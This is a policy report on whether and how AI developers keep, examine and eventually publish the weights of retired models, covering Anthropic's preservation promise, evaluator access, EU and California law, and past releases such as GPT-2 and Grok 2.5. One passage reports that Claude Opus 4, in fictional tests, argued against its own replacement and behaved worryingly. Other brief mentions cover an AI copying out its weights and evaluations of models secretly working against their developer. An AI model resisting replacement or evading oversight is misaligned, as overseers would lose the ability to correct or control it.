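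Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models. According to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, neither joined the alliance that Nvidia formed three days after the letter to develop and share open security tools. By signing, they opposed broad restrictions on open models, a much smaller commitment than opening their own best ones.

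In a reply that Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing to run them and are useful to businesses and researchers. But he disputes the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

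His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether open ones carry extra risk. Less capable models would be exempt.

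The Hugging Face incident does not contradict Amodei, because it concerns hacking, where defenders can act quickly. Even in hacking, it is uncertain whether defenders have the advantage. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one success while defenders must guard against every possible attack, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to benefit more in the short term. Amodei has the stronger argument on biology, since the signatories do not explain how giving more people access to a model would speed up vaccine production.

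Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply mentions retired models. The signatories' argument about defence is weaker for these models, because an old model is less useful against attackers who use the latest ones. Their argument about outside scrutiny still applies, especially if the old model shares parts with current products. Amodei's proposal depends on a model's ability, not its age, so a retired model would count as a public good if it were harmless, but a dangerous one would remain dangerous however long its developer waited. He does not commit Anthropic to publishing any of its own retired models.

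## Keeping and examining models without publishing them

Anthropic has promised to keep its retired models, though it has not promised to publish them. Keeping a model costs little. If a developer deletes the weights, nobody can release the model, study it or rerun an old experiment on it. Training it again would be expensive and would produce a somewhat different model.

### Anthropic's promise

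On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from that date on. It promised to keep them for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not cover earlier internal models, experimental models that saw little use, the training data or the training recipe. It also gives nobody a right to use a stored model.

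Storing a model is cheap, since even the weights of one as large as Llama 3.1 405B fit on one ordinary hard drive. Running it is expensive, because the chips must be kept available however few requests arrive. Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to how many it serves.

Anthropic lists four drawbacks of retiring models. Some customers prefer a particular old model. Researchers can learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. Models may also resist retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when the test left it no other option, behaved in ways that worried its developers. Anthropic hopes models will resist retirement less if it is less final. The fourth drawback, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have interests that retirement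 harms.

The first two are enough to justify storage. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, dismissed two of the four as science fiction but fully supported archiving the weights.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts most of Anthropic's case but objects to a promise without exceptions. Tests before launch can miss dangerous abilities, so someone might discover months later that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Thieves might then steal the stored weights, or an AI system might copy them out, so Häggström thinks the company might have to delete them and break its promise. As a compromise, a reader of his essay suggested keeping the dangerous model on an offline machine where researchers could study it, with a set date for deletion. Anthropic would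 lose little by adding an exception like this, since it would never publish the weights of a model that dangerous anyway.

### Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, launched in March 2024, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but unlike the other retired models, it remained available in two ways, which *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explained. Paying subscribers could still choose it on Anthropic's website, and programmers could apply for access, which Anthropic intended to grant liberally.

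The second exception was a newsletter for Opus 3. Before retiring a model, Anthropic now interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences it expresses. Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings and reflections", so the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them. Several people quoted by Mowshowitz doubted that a model answers Anthropic's employees the way it answers other people, and one suggested outside interviewers. Mowshowitz was not sure that outsiders would get more genuine answers.

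Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because users and staff were fond of it, so researchers who need a less well-liked model for a comparison cannot count on having access to it.

### Other companies

OpenAI has been less formal. When it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, Sam Altman posted that the company would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" and give them to historians one day. He gave no date or conditions, and he was talking only about GPT-4.

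OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and restored it within days after users protested. Programmers can still use the model, so OpenAI must still have the weights, but keeping them is a business decision that it could reverse.

Google's published retirement rules for its Gemini models cover when access ends and which model to use instead, but not what happens to the weights. In November 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories. Most developers probably keep their old weights anyway, because storage is cheap and old models are useful for comparison. A new manager or a server cleanup could end that practice without anyone outside the company noticing. Open-weight models are much less likely to be lost, since many people hold copies.

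### Custody and escrow

Even Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its weights would be among its most valuable assets, and a court might sell them to pay creditors. The buyer might not feel bound by a voluntary promise on Anthropic's website. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could feasibly commit to handing the weights over to someone else, who would hold them until they were safe to release.

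Software companies already use a similar arrangement, called escrow. A supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who hands it to the customer if the supplier fails or stops maintaining the product. The developer of a language model would deposit the weights and the code needed to run them. The custodian would run the model once and compare its answers with a recorded set to check that the deposit was complete. It would then encrypt the files and store copies in several places.

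Whoever holds the encryption key controls the model, so it is safer to divide the key among several institutions. A method called secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, does this. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

y = 7 + 3x

Each of the three holders gets one point on a line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which has a starting value of 7 at x = 0. One point is not enough, because lines with every possible starting value pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and they replace the line with a curve when more than two holders must agree.

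The key could be split among five holders, such as the developer, a national library, a university, a government testing body such as Britain's AISI, and an independent trustee, with any three able to recover it. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of losing its share over 20 years. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least three lose their shares and the model becomes unrecoverable is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian. Theft also becomes harder, because a thief with a 5% chance of getting each share would have about a 0.1% chance of getting three. These figures are too optimistic if the holders are all in one country, whose government could order them to cooperate.

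Deciding when the holders should use the key is harder. A library can easily check whether the company still exists, but whether the model is safe to release depends on the tests of marginal risk and dangerous ability described earlier, which a library cannot run itself. The agreement could therefore have the custodian take charge of the weights if the developer failed, but keep them private unless a body with the right expertise approved their release. No large developer is known to have set up such an arrangement.

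People can still use a model that is held in custody. Janus, a pseudonymous commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, suggested that a company unwilling to pay to run an old model could let a trusted third party run it. Users would get answers without the weights being made public.

### Outside examiners at Anthropic

The public learns nothing from a stored model about how it was built or how dangerous it was. Since 2026, developers have let a few outsiders examine private information if those outsiders agree to publish only part of what they find. These arrangements cover current models, but similar terms could apply to retired ones.

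Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included the models' raw reasoning text. The terms of access varied. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

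In September, after an OpenAI research model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation, reports that as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in private negotiations, because they feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

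Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

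Competition is a better explanation than safety for why Anthropic withholds the network's architecture from these six people, because it trusts them with information about its safeguards, some of which might help a criminal.

Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest tier carry out only narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at this tier. Yet SecureBio's own rules don't allow developers to redact results to hide unfavourable findings. If Anthropic refused approval to hide such findings, SecureBio would have to break either its own rules or its agreement with Anthropic.

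In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The report had five redactions, four of them labelled as intellectual property. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence of risk was largely commercially sensitive too, because a record of what makes research faster would help a competitor.

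Even so, the arrangement gave readers information they could not have gotten from Anthropic's own publications. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two times, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

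METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone reading only the public report would have had little basis for that disagreement.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. These organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. The terms of the agreements differ, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

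| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Free to talk only with pre-approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
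| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs by studying the models' internals | Intended mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

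Critics replied that this was not the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say over much of what assessors examine. The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support its objection.

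Both programmes depend on the goodwill of the company being examined. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But banks cannot choose their examiners, who get their powers from the law, whereas METR works under an agreement with Anthropic.

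A deeper objection is that there are no agreed standards for judging the evidence. A financial auditor can give a short verdict because accountants agree on what correct accounts look like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that people cannot develop such standards if they must rely on "opaque judgment", so the evidence itself should be public. Redacting it therefore does more damage in AI than in banking.

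Letting some redactions expire could reduce this damage. A passage kept secret because it would help other developers move faster should lose most of its value to them once they have found the same methods. When a company and its evaluators make a commercial redaction, they could set a date after which the passage would become public unless the company showed that it still needed protection. Redactions made to prevent weapons development would have no such date.

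### Research access to retired models

Researchers who want to study an old closed model usually need either its answers or its activations. Answers are easy to provide, and Anthropic provides them for Opus 3 through an application process. A company could save money by running each retired model for only a few days a month, which would be enough to repeat an experiment but not to support a business that depended on the model.

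Activations are harder to provide without giving away the weights. Much of a network consists of steps that multiply one list of numbers by a table of weights to produce another list. If the first list has 8,000 numbers, someone can calculate the whole table exactly from 8,000 independent examples of the input and output, which a text of about 20 pages would supply. Letting researchers download every activation would therefore be close to publishing the model, because they could repeat the calculation for each step and recover most of it.

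Instead of publishing a model, a developer could run researchers' code on it using the developer's own computers and return only the results, such as how strongly one pattern of activation predicts a wrong answer. The developer would limit how much data leaves and check for attempts to reconstruct the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already lets scientists run remote experiments on the internals of large open-weight models, which means much of the software exists. For closed models, a developer would also have to pay for the computing and the checks.

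### What European law requires

Evaluators have only the access that companies grant them, but regulators can demand information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including each model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, and the computation and energy used to train it. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for this documentation, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. The public gets only a summary of the training data, on an official template. Developers of open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk".

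The Commission may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and ask for source code. The developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

If a model was already on the European market before August 2025, its developer has longer to comply, until August 2, 2027. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o before then, so it may never have to produce the file or the summary for that model.

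A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Signatories keep each version of a model's documentation for ten years after they put the model on the market, which is far longer than most models remain on sale. Regulators can therefore still ask about a retired model, but the code does not make the documentation public when the ten years end.

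The code also expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models in many cases. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and that evaluators often get limited access to the model and little information or time. A company could follow the code while giving evaluators much weaker terms than METR has at Anthropic.

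### California's two laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation. The largest companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes a summary of the model's catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

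A developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require it to publish that text afterwards. The state can use the stored text only to check the company's past conduct, although the end of the five years would have been a natural time to ask whether a trade secret still mattered.

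AB 2013, which took effect on the same day, requires developers to post a general description of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians, if they released or substantially changed the system since January 2022. The description must include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. Unlike SB 53, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

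Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late December 2025 to block enforcement of AB 2013. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, so forcing it to publish the details amounted to taking its property without payment. It also argued that the law was vague and violated its freedom of speech by compelling it to speak.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show it was likely to win. The law stayed in force, but the judge did not finally decide whether it is constitutional. A later victory would help xAI less if it had already published the details. But the law requires only a high-level summary, which a company can write without revealing a usable list of its data.

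AB 2013 applies the same disclosure rules to older models as to new ones. A company that still offers a model from 2023 has to describe the model's training data, but it probably would not have to if it had withdrawn the model before 2026.

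## What developers have released, and when

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's laws require a company to publish the weights of an old model, so every release so far has been the developer's choice. The table lists the best-known models whose weights came out after the model itself, several models whose weights remain private, and OpenAI's gpt-oss for comparison. The delay is the time from a model's announcement or first public use to the release of its largest version. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

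| Model | First available | Weights released | Delay | Licence | Main missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | November 2019 | 264 days | Modified MIT | Training data and code |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | January 2021 | April 2022 | 15 months | MIT | Training data and code |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months | Apache 2.0 | Chat version, training data |
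| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months | xAI Community License | Base version, training code, any account of the data |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | March 2025 | June 2025 | 106 days | Apache 2.0 | Training data |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | August 2025 | None | Apache 2.0 | Base version, training data and code |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days | — | — |
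| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | No | Over 6 years so far | None | Weights |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | No | Over 3 years so far | None | Weights |
| Retired Claude models (Anthropic) | From March 2023 | No | Up to 3 years 8 months so far | None | Weights |
| Retired Gemini models (Google) | From December 2023 | No | Up to 3 years so far | None | Weights |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | No | 21 months so far | None | Weights |

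The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the legal notices. The only evidence that a model is unreleased is that no release is on record as of early December 2026.

### GPT-2 and CLIP

Commey calls GPT-2's delayed release the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on November 5. OpenAI watched for misuse throughout and reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of any. In August, two computer science graduates from Brown University had already published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

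GPT-2 was still OpenAI's best language model when the company finished releasing it, since GPT-3 did not appear until the following year. OpenAI did not sell access to GPT-2, so it lost no revenue by publishing the model. GPT-2 is therefore a good precedent for testing a new model in stages, but a weak one for publishing a commercial model after its replacement.

In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk presents the release of GPT-2 as an example of the company's early openness. According to HackerNoon's *OpenAI Sued by Elon Musk for Violating Non-Profit Charter*, the complaint quotes OpenAI's hope that GPT-2 would "be useful to developers of future powerful models". In OpenAI's announcement, those words refer to the staged release, which the company offered as a test case for others to learn from. OpenAI did not follow this procedure with GPT-3.

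OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, more slowly than GPT-2, and the release drew much less attention. OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, published small versions at once, and added larger ones until April 2022. As with GPT-2, it had no paying customers to lose.

### xAI's two releases

xAI, Musk's company, makes the Grok chatbot. It published the weights of Grok-1 on March 17, 2024, about four months after the chatbot's launch and 17 days after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission. A company whose owner was making that complaint had an obvious reason to publish something.

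xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters. The weights were a "checkpoint", a copy saved at one point in training, in this case at the end of the long first stage in October 2023. xAI had not yet trained this version to hold a conversation, so anyone who downloaded it got a program that continued text, and had to do the later training themselves to get a chatbot. Willison, in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that the download was 318 gigabytes, that running it would probably take 320 gigabytes of memory, and that xAI had revealed very little about the training data.

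Grok-1 was also current when xAI released it. The company was still selling a chatbot built on the model, and it announced the successor, Grok-1.5, eleven days later.

In August 2025, xAI released a model that Musk called Grok 2.5, though its download page calls it Grok 2. Musk described it as xAI's best model of the year before, and the company had since launched Grok 3 and Grok 4. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports that the download was about 500 gigabytes and that running the model took eight chips with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. Eight 40-gigabyte chips hold 320 gigabytes in total, so the model fits on them only in compressed form.

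The licence was also much stricter. Research and non-commercial use are free, but commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and anyone who redistributes the model must add the words "Powered by xAI", according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Nobody may use Grok 2 to develop or train another large AI model. The engineer Tim Kellogg said the licence had "some anti-competitive terms", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. These restrictions mean the model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although Musk announced it as open source.

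The ban on training other models suggests that xAI thought competitors could still gain something from a year-old model that it had replaced twice, but it could also be a routine legal precaution. The ban protects xAI only against distillation and direct reuse, not against competitors who copy the design.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists no base weights, training code or information about the training data. xAI published only the base version of Grok-1 and only the chat version of Grok 2.5. A researcher who wants to know how xAI's later training changes a model's behaviour needs both versions of the same model, and xAI has never published both.

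### The promise of Grok 3

When Musk announced the release of Grok 2.5 on August 23, 2025, he said xAI would make Grok 3 open source "in about 6 months", which meant late February 2026. Shortly before then, someone on X asked him whether it would, and he replied "Yes", as LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported on February 9. He did not give a new date.

The subject came up again that spring at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, showed the court old emails about how open OpenAI should be, including one in which Musk answered "yup" to the suggestion that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. Savitt then asked whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced versions of Grok. Musk answered, "No, but it will", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running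 account of the trial.

On July 15, xAI published the code of Grok Build, a programming assistant that runs on Grok 4.5. The release included the assistant's main program, tools, interface and extension system, but not the weights of Grok 3 or any other model. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) reports that researchers had found earlier versions of the assistant uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's servers without clear consent. With the code public, users can check where their files go.

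As of early December 2026, xAI has apparently still not released Grok 3's weights, more than nine months after the date Musk gave. One possible reason is that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share know-how, since Grok 4 appears, from xAI's launch presentation, to have used the same first stage of training. That is a guess, and Musk may just have had other priorities. His promise was informal, with no conditions and no consequence for missing the date.

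### OpenAI's remarks about its old models

OpenAI has never promised to release GPT-3 or GPT-4, but its leaders have answered questions about releasing older models. During the company's Reddit session in January 2025, a user asked whether it would consider open-sourcing models that were no longer state of the art. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, replied that "we'll definitely think about doing more of this" (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*). In another reply, which Sherrer reproduces, he said that OpenAI had done this with previous models but had made no final decisions.

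OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT three months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 retires at the end of April* reports that programmers could still use it, that Altman had put its development cost at more than $100 million, and that it was still central to several copyright disputes, including a lawsuit by the New York Times. Those disputes are a reason to keep the weights private however old the model is, because publishers could search released weights for memorised articles without asking a court for access.

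Altman gave OpenAI's fullest answer in a livestream on October 28, 2025, which the company lists among its replays as "Built to benefit everyone". *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025) is a transcript of the livestream, though its host website gives the wrong date, November 25. An anonymous viewer asked whether OpenAI would ever open-source old models such as the original GPT-4. Altman said the company might release them "as museum artifacts someday", but that GPT-4 was "not a particularly useful open source model. It's big. It's not that good." He thought OpenAI could probably make a very small model that was more powerful than GPT-4, and that this would be useful to people.

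Altman argued in this answer that almost nobody would benefit, and he did not mention competition or safety. In terms of the earlier calculation of when release is worthwhile, he was saying that B is small, whatever the losses.

His argument holds for people who want a model to work with. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is correct, GPT-4 would take 1,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. That would require 23 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $575,000 at the $25,000 per chip that Solaiman and colleagues used. The larger version of gpt-oss, which had come out less than three months earlier, runs on one such chip and is a far better model. The argument does not hold for historians, or for researchers who want to repeat an experiment on GPT-4, because a better model cannot replace the one they need.

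"Someday" is a weak commitment. In the same session, several viewers asked about GPT-4o, and Altman said that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" but would not promise to keep it forever. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT three and a half months later. Altman may have described the plans accurately in October, but they changed quickly.

### Building a new model for release

By the time of the livestream, OpenAI had already published a new open model instead of an old one. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had announced the plan that spring. Willison (2025) quotes Lightcap's explanation that customers increasingly wanted to run models in places a hosted service could not reach. Some wanted to fine-tune a model for a special task or get faster responses, and others needed to keep their data on their own machines. Lambert, in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, quotes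 Lightcap as saying that developers and many business and government customers had asked for an open model. An outdated flagship that requires a rack of expensive chips would have met few of these needs.

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one came close to o4-mini on the main reasoning tests. OpenAI had launched o4-mini less than four months earlier and was still selling it. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not counting staff and failed experiments. Releasing GPT-4's weights would have required no new training. OpenAI instead spent more and gave away a model much closer to its current products, so losing sales was evidently not its main concern about releasing old weights.

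A better explanation is that releasing an old flagship could reveal clever designs the company still uses. Weights work only with the architecture they were trained for, so the company cannot replace such a design with an ordinary one before release. It has to publish the design or keep the model private. A developer building a model for release can avoid the problem by using only designs that competitors already know.

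OpenAI appears to have kept its proprietary techniques out of its open model, gpt-oss. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, noticed before the launch that gpt-oss used only publicly known components, and thought this was deliberate. Aleksa Gordić, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that companies in OpenAI's position try to be as useful to the public as possible while leaking as little intellectual property as they can, and that Meta and Mistral had also left proprietary information out of their open models.

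The technical documentation supports Patel. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites a published reference for nearly every part of the design, including how the model tracks word order and handles long inputs. The most unusual features it mentions are small changes to one standard function. The design is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router decides which sections of the network, called experts, process each token. The router is a standard one, and in the larger model it selects four of the 128 experts in each layer for each token. This contradicts Goldman's article, which states that OpenAI kept the routing mechanism secret and that the design uses 12 of 64 experts. OpenAI could not have hidden the router, because the model does not run without it.

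The developer of a new model can also choose its training data with release in mind, which is not possible for a model that finished training years ago. The developer can leave out text that might lead to a lawsuit. It can also filter out hazardous material, as OpenAI did with some biology before testing the most harm an attacker could do with gpt-oss. Outsiders cannot check how careful OpenAI was about copyright, because the model card describes the data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge.

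Still, gpt-oss did expose the kind of reasoning text that OpenAI hides in its hosted models. OpenAI trained it to reason with methods similar to those it used for o3. Anyone who runs it can read its full reasoning, and the Apache licence lets competitors train on what it writes. OpenAI probably accepted this because DeepSeek R1's full reasoning had been visible for six months, so competitors already had a substitute.

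Google takes a similar approach. Since February 2024 it has released Gemma, a separate family of small open-weight models that it says it builds with the same research and technology as Gemini. It has not released the weights of its retired Gemini models.

### Publishing to discourage competitors

OpenAI had considered building a model for release much earlier, for reasons it did not make public. On October 1, 2022, Altman wrote to the board that he wanted to create a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He expected the release to discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models, and added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage.

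Stability AI, a British company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. OpenAI had unintentionally helped, because Stable Diffusion used a version of OpenAI's CLIP model, published that January, to interpret the user's description of an image.

Besides Altman, other OpenAI leaders discussed Stability in messages from 2022. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a text in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, who became chief technology officer that year, wanted to reach more developers and thought this would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks in response to Stability's imminent release of a similar one.

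The court case made these private messages public, and Heath chose them from thousands of pages, so they are not a balanced record of OpenAI's thinking. Altman's email could also be read as concern for safety, since fewer well-funded laboratories might mean fewer people releasing powerful models carelessly. Sutskever's text is harder to read that way.

The plan relied on free models discouraging investment in new competitors. Suppose a new company asks investors for $10 million to train a language model. If a free model is already as good as the one it hopes to build, the company will struggle to charge for its own, and the investors are likely to refuse. This works only while the free model is about as good as what newcomers could make. A model with GPT-3's abilities might have deterred investors in 2022, but it would deter nobody today because people can already download much better ones.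 The plan therefore gave developers a reason to release a model early, and that reason disappears as the model ages.

OpenAI did not carry out the plan. It released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, which came almost three years after the email. By then, the competitors it was responding to were Chinese. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published with gpt-oss, argues that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow, and calls AI models "a form of soft power". This reason also applies only to models good enough for people to adopt.

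### Chinese and European developers

Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 is the clearest Chinese example of a closed model that later became open. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next flagship model on June 30. It launched ERNIE 4.5 as a hosted service on March 16 and published the weights on June 30 as promised, under the Apache licence. The model was then only three and a half months old, though it was no longer Baidu's newest, because the company had introduced a faster "Turbo" version in April.

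Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening its hosted service, and five days after the White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's model. The delay had little to do with the model's age. Commey points out that people gain effective access to a model this demanding only once they also have the hardware and software to run it, which for many would be after the day of release.

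In September 2025, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights. In August 2026, it published weights for a newer flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, rather than for Qwen3-Max. The release was a reduced version of the model, with limits on commercial use.

The European developer Mistral launched Mistral Large in February 2024 as a hosted model only. In July it launched Mistral Large 2 and published the weights the same day, under a licence that allowed research but required businesses to pay for a separate one. Mistral did not release the weights of the first Mistral Large, even though anyone could download its better successor. An older Mistral model, known as "miqu", became available only through a leak.

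### When release is worth it to the developer

Grok 2.5 is the only model in the table that a company sold as its flagship, clearly surpassed with later models, and then published. One such release does not establish a norm, especially since the same company missed its date for publishing the next model. Companies that want to publish weights usually do so at launch or within a few months, or they build a separate model to release.

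Their motives help to explain this. OpenAI wanted to serve customers who needed a good model on their own hardware, and to compete with Chinese developers for influence. Baidu was responding to DeepSeek's popularity. xAI made both its releases within three weeks of prominent news about OpenAI, the first after Musk sued the company and the second after it released gpt-oss, which suggests that publicity played a part. Developers can achieve all these aims with a model close to the best available, but hardly any with one that is three years old.

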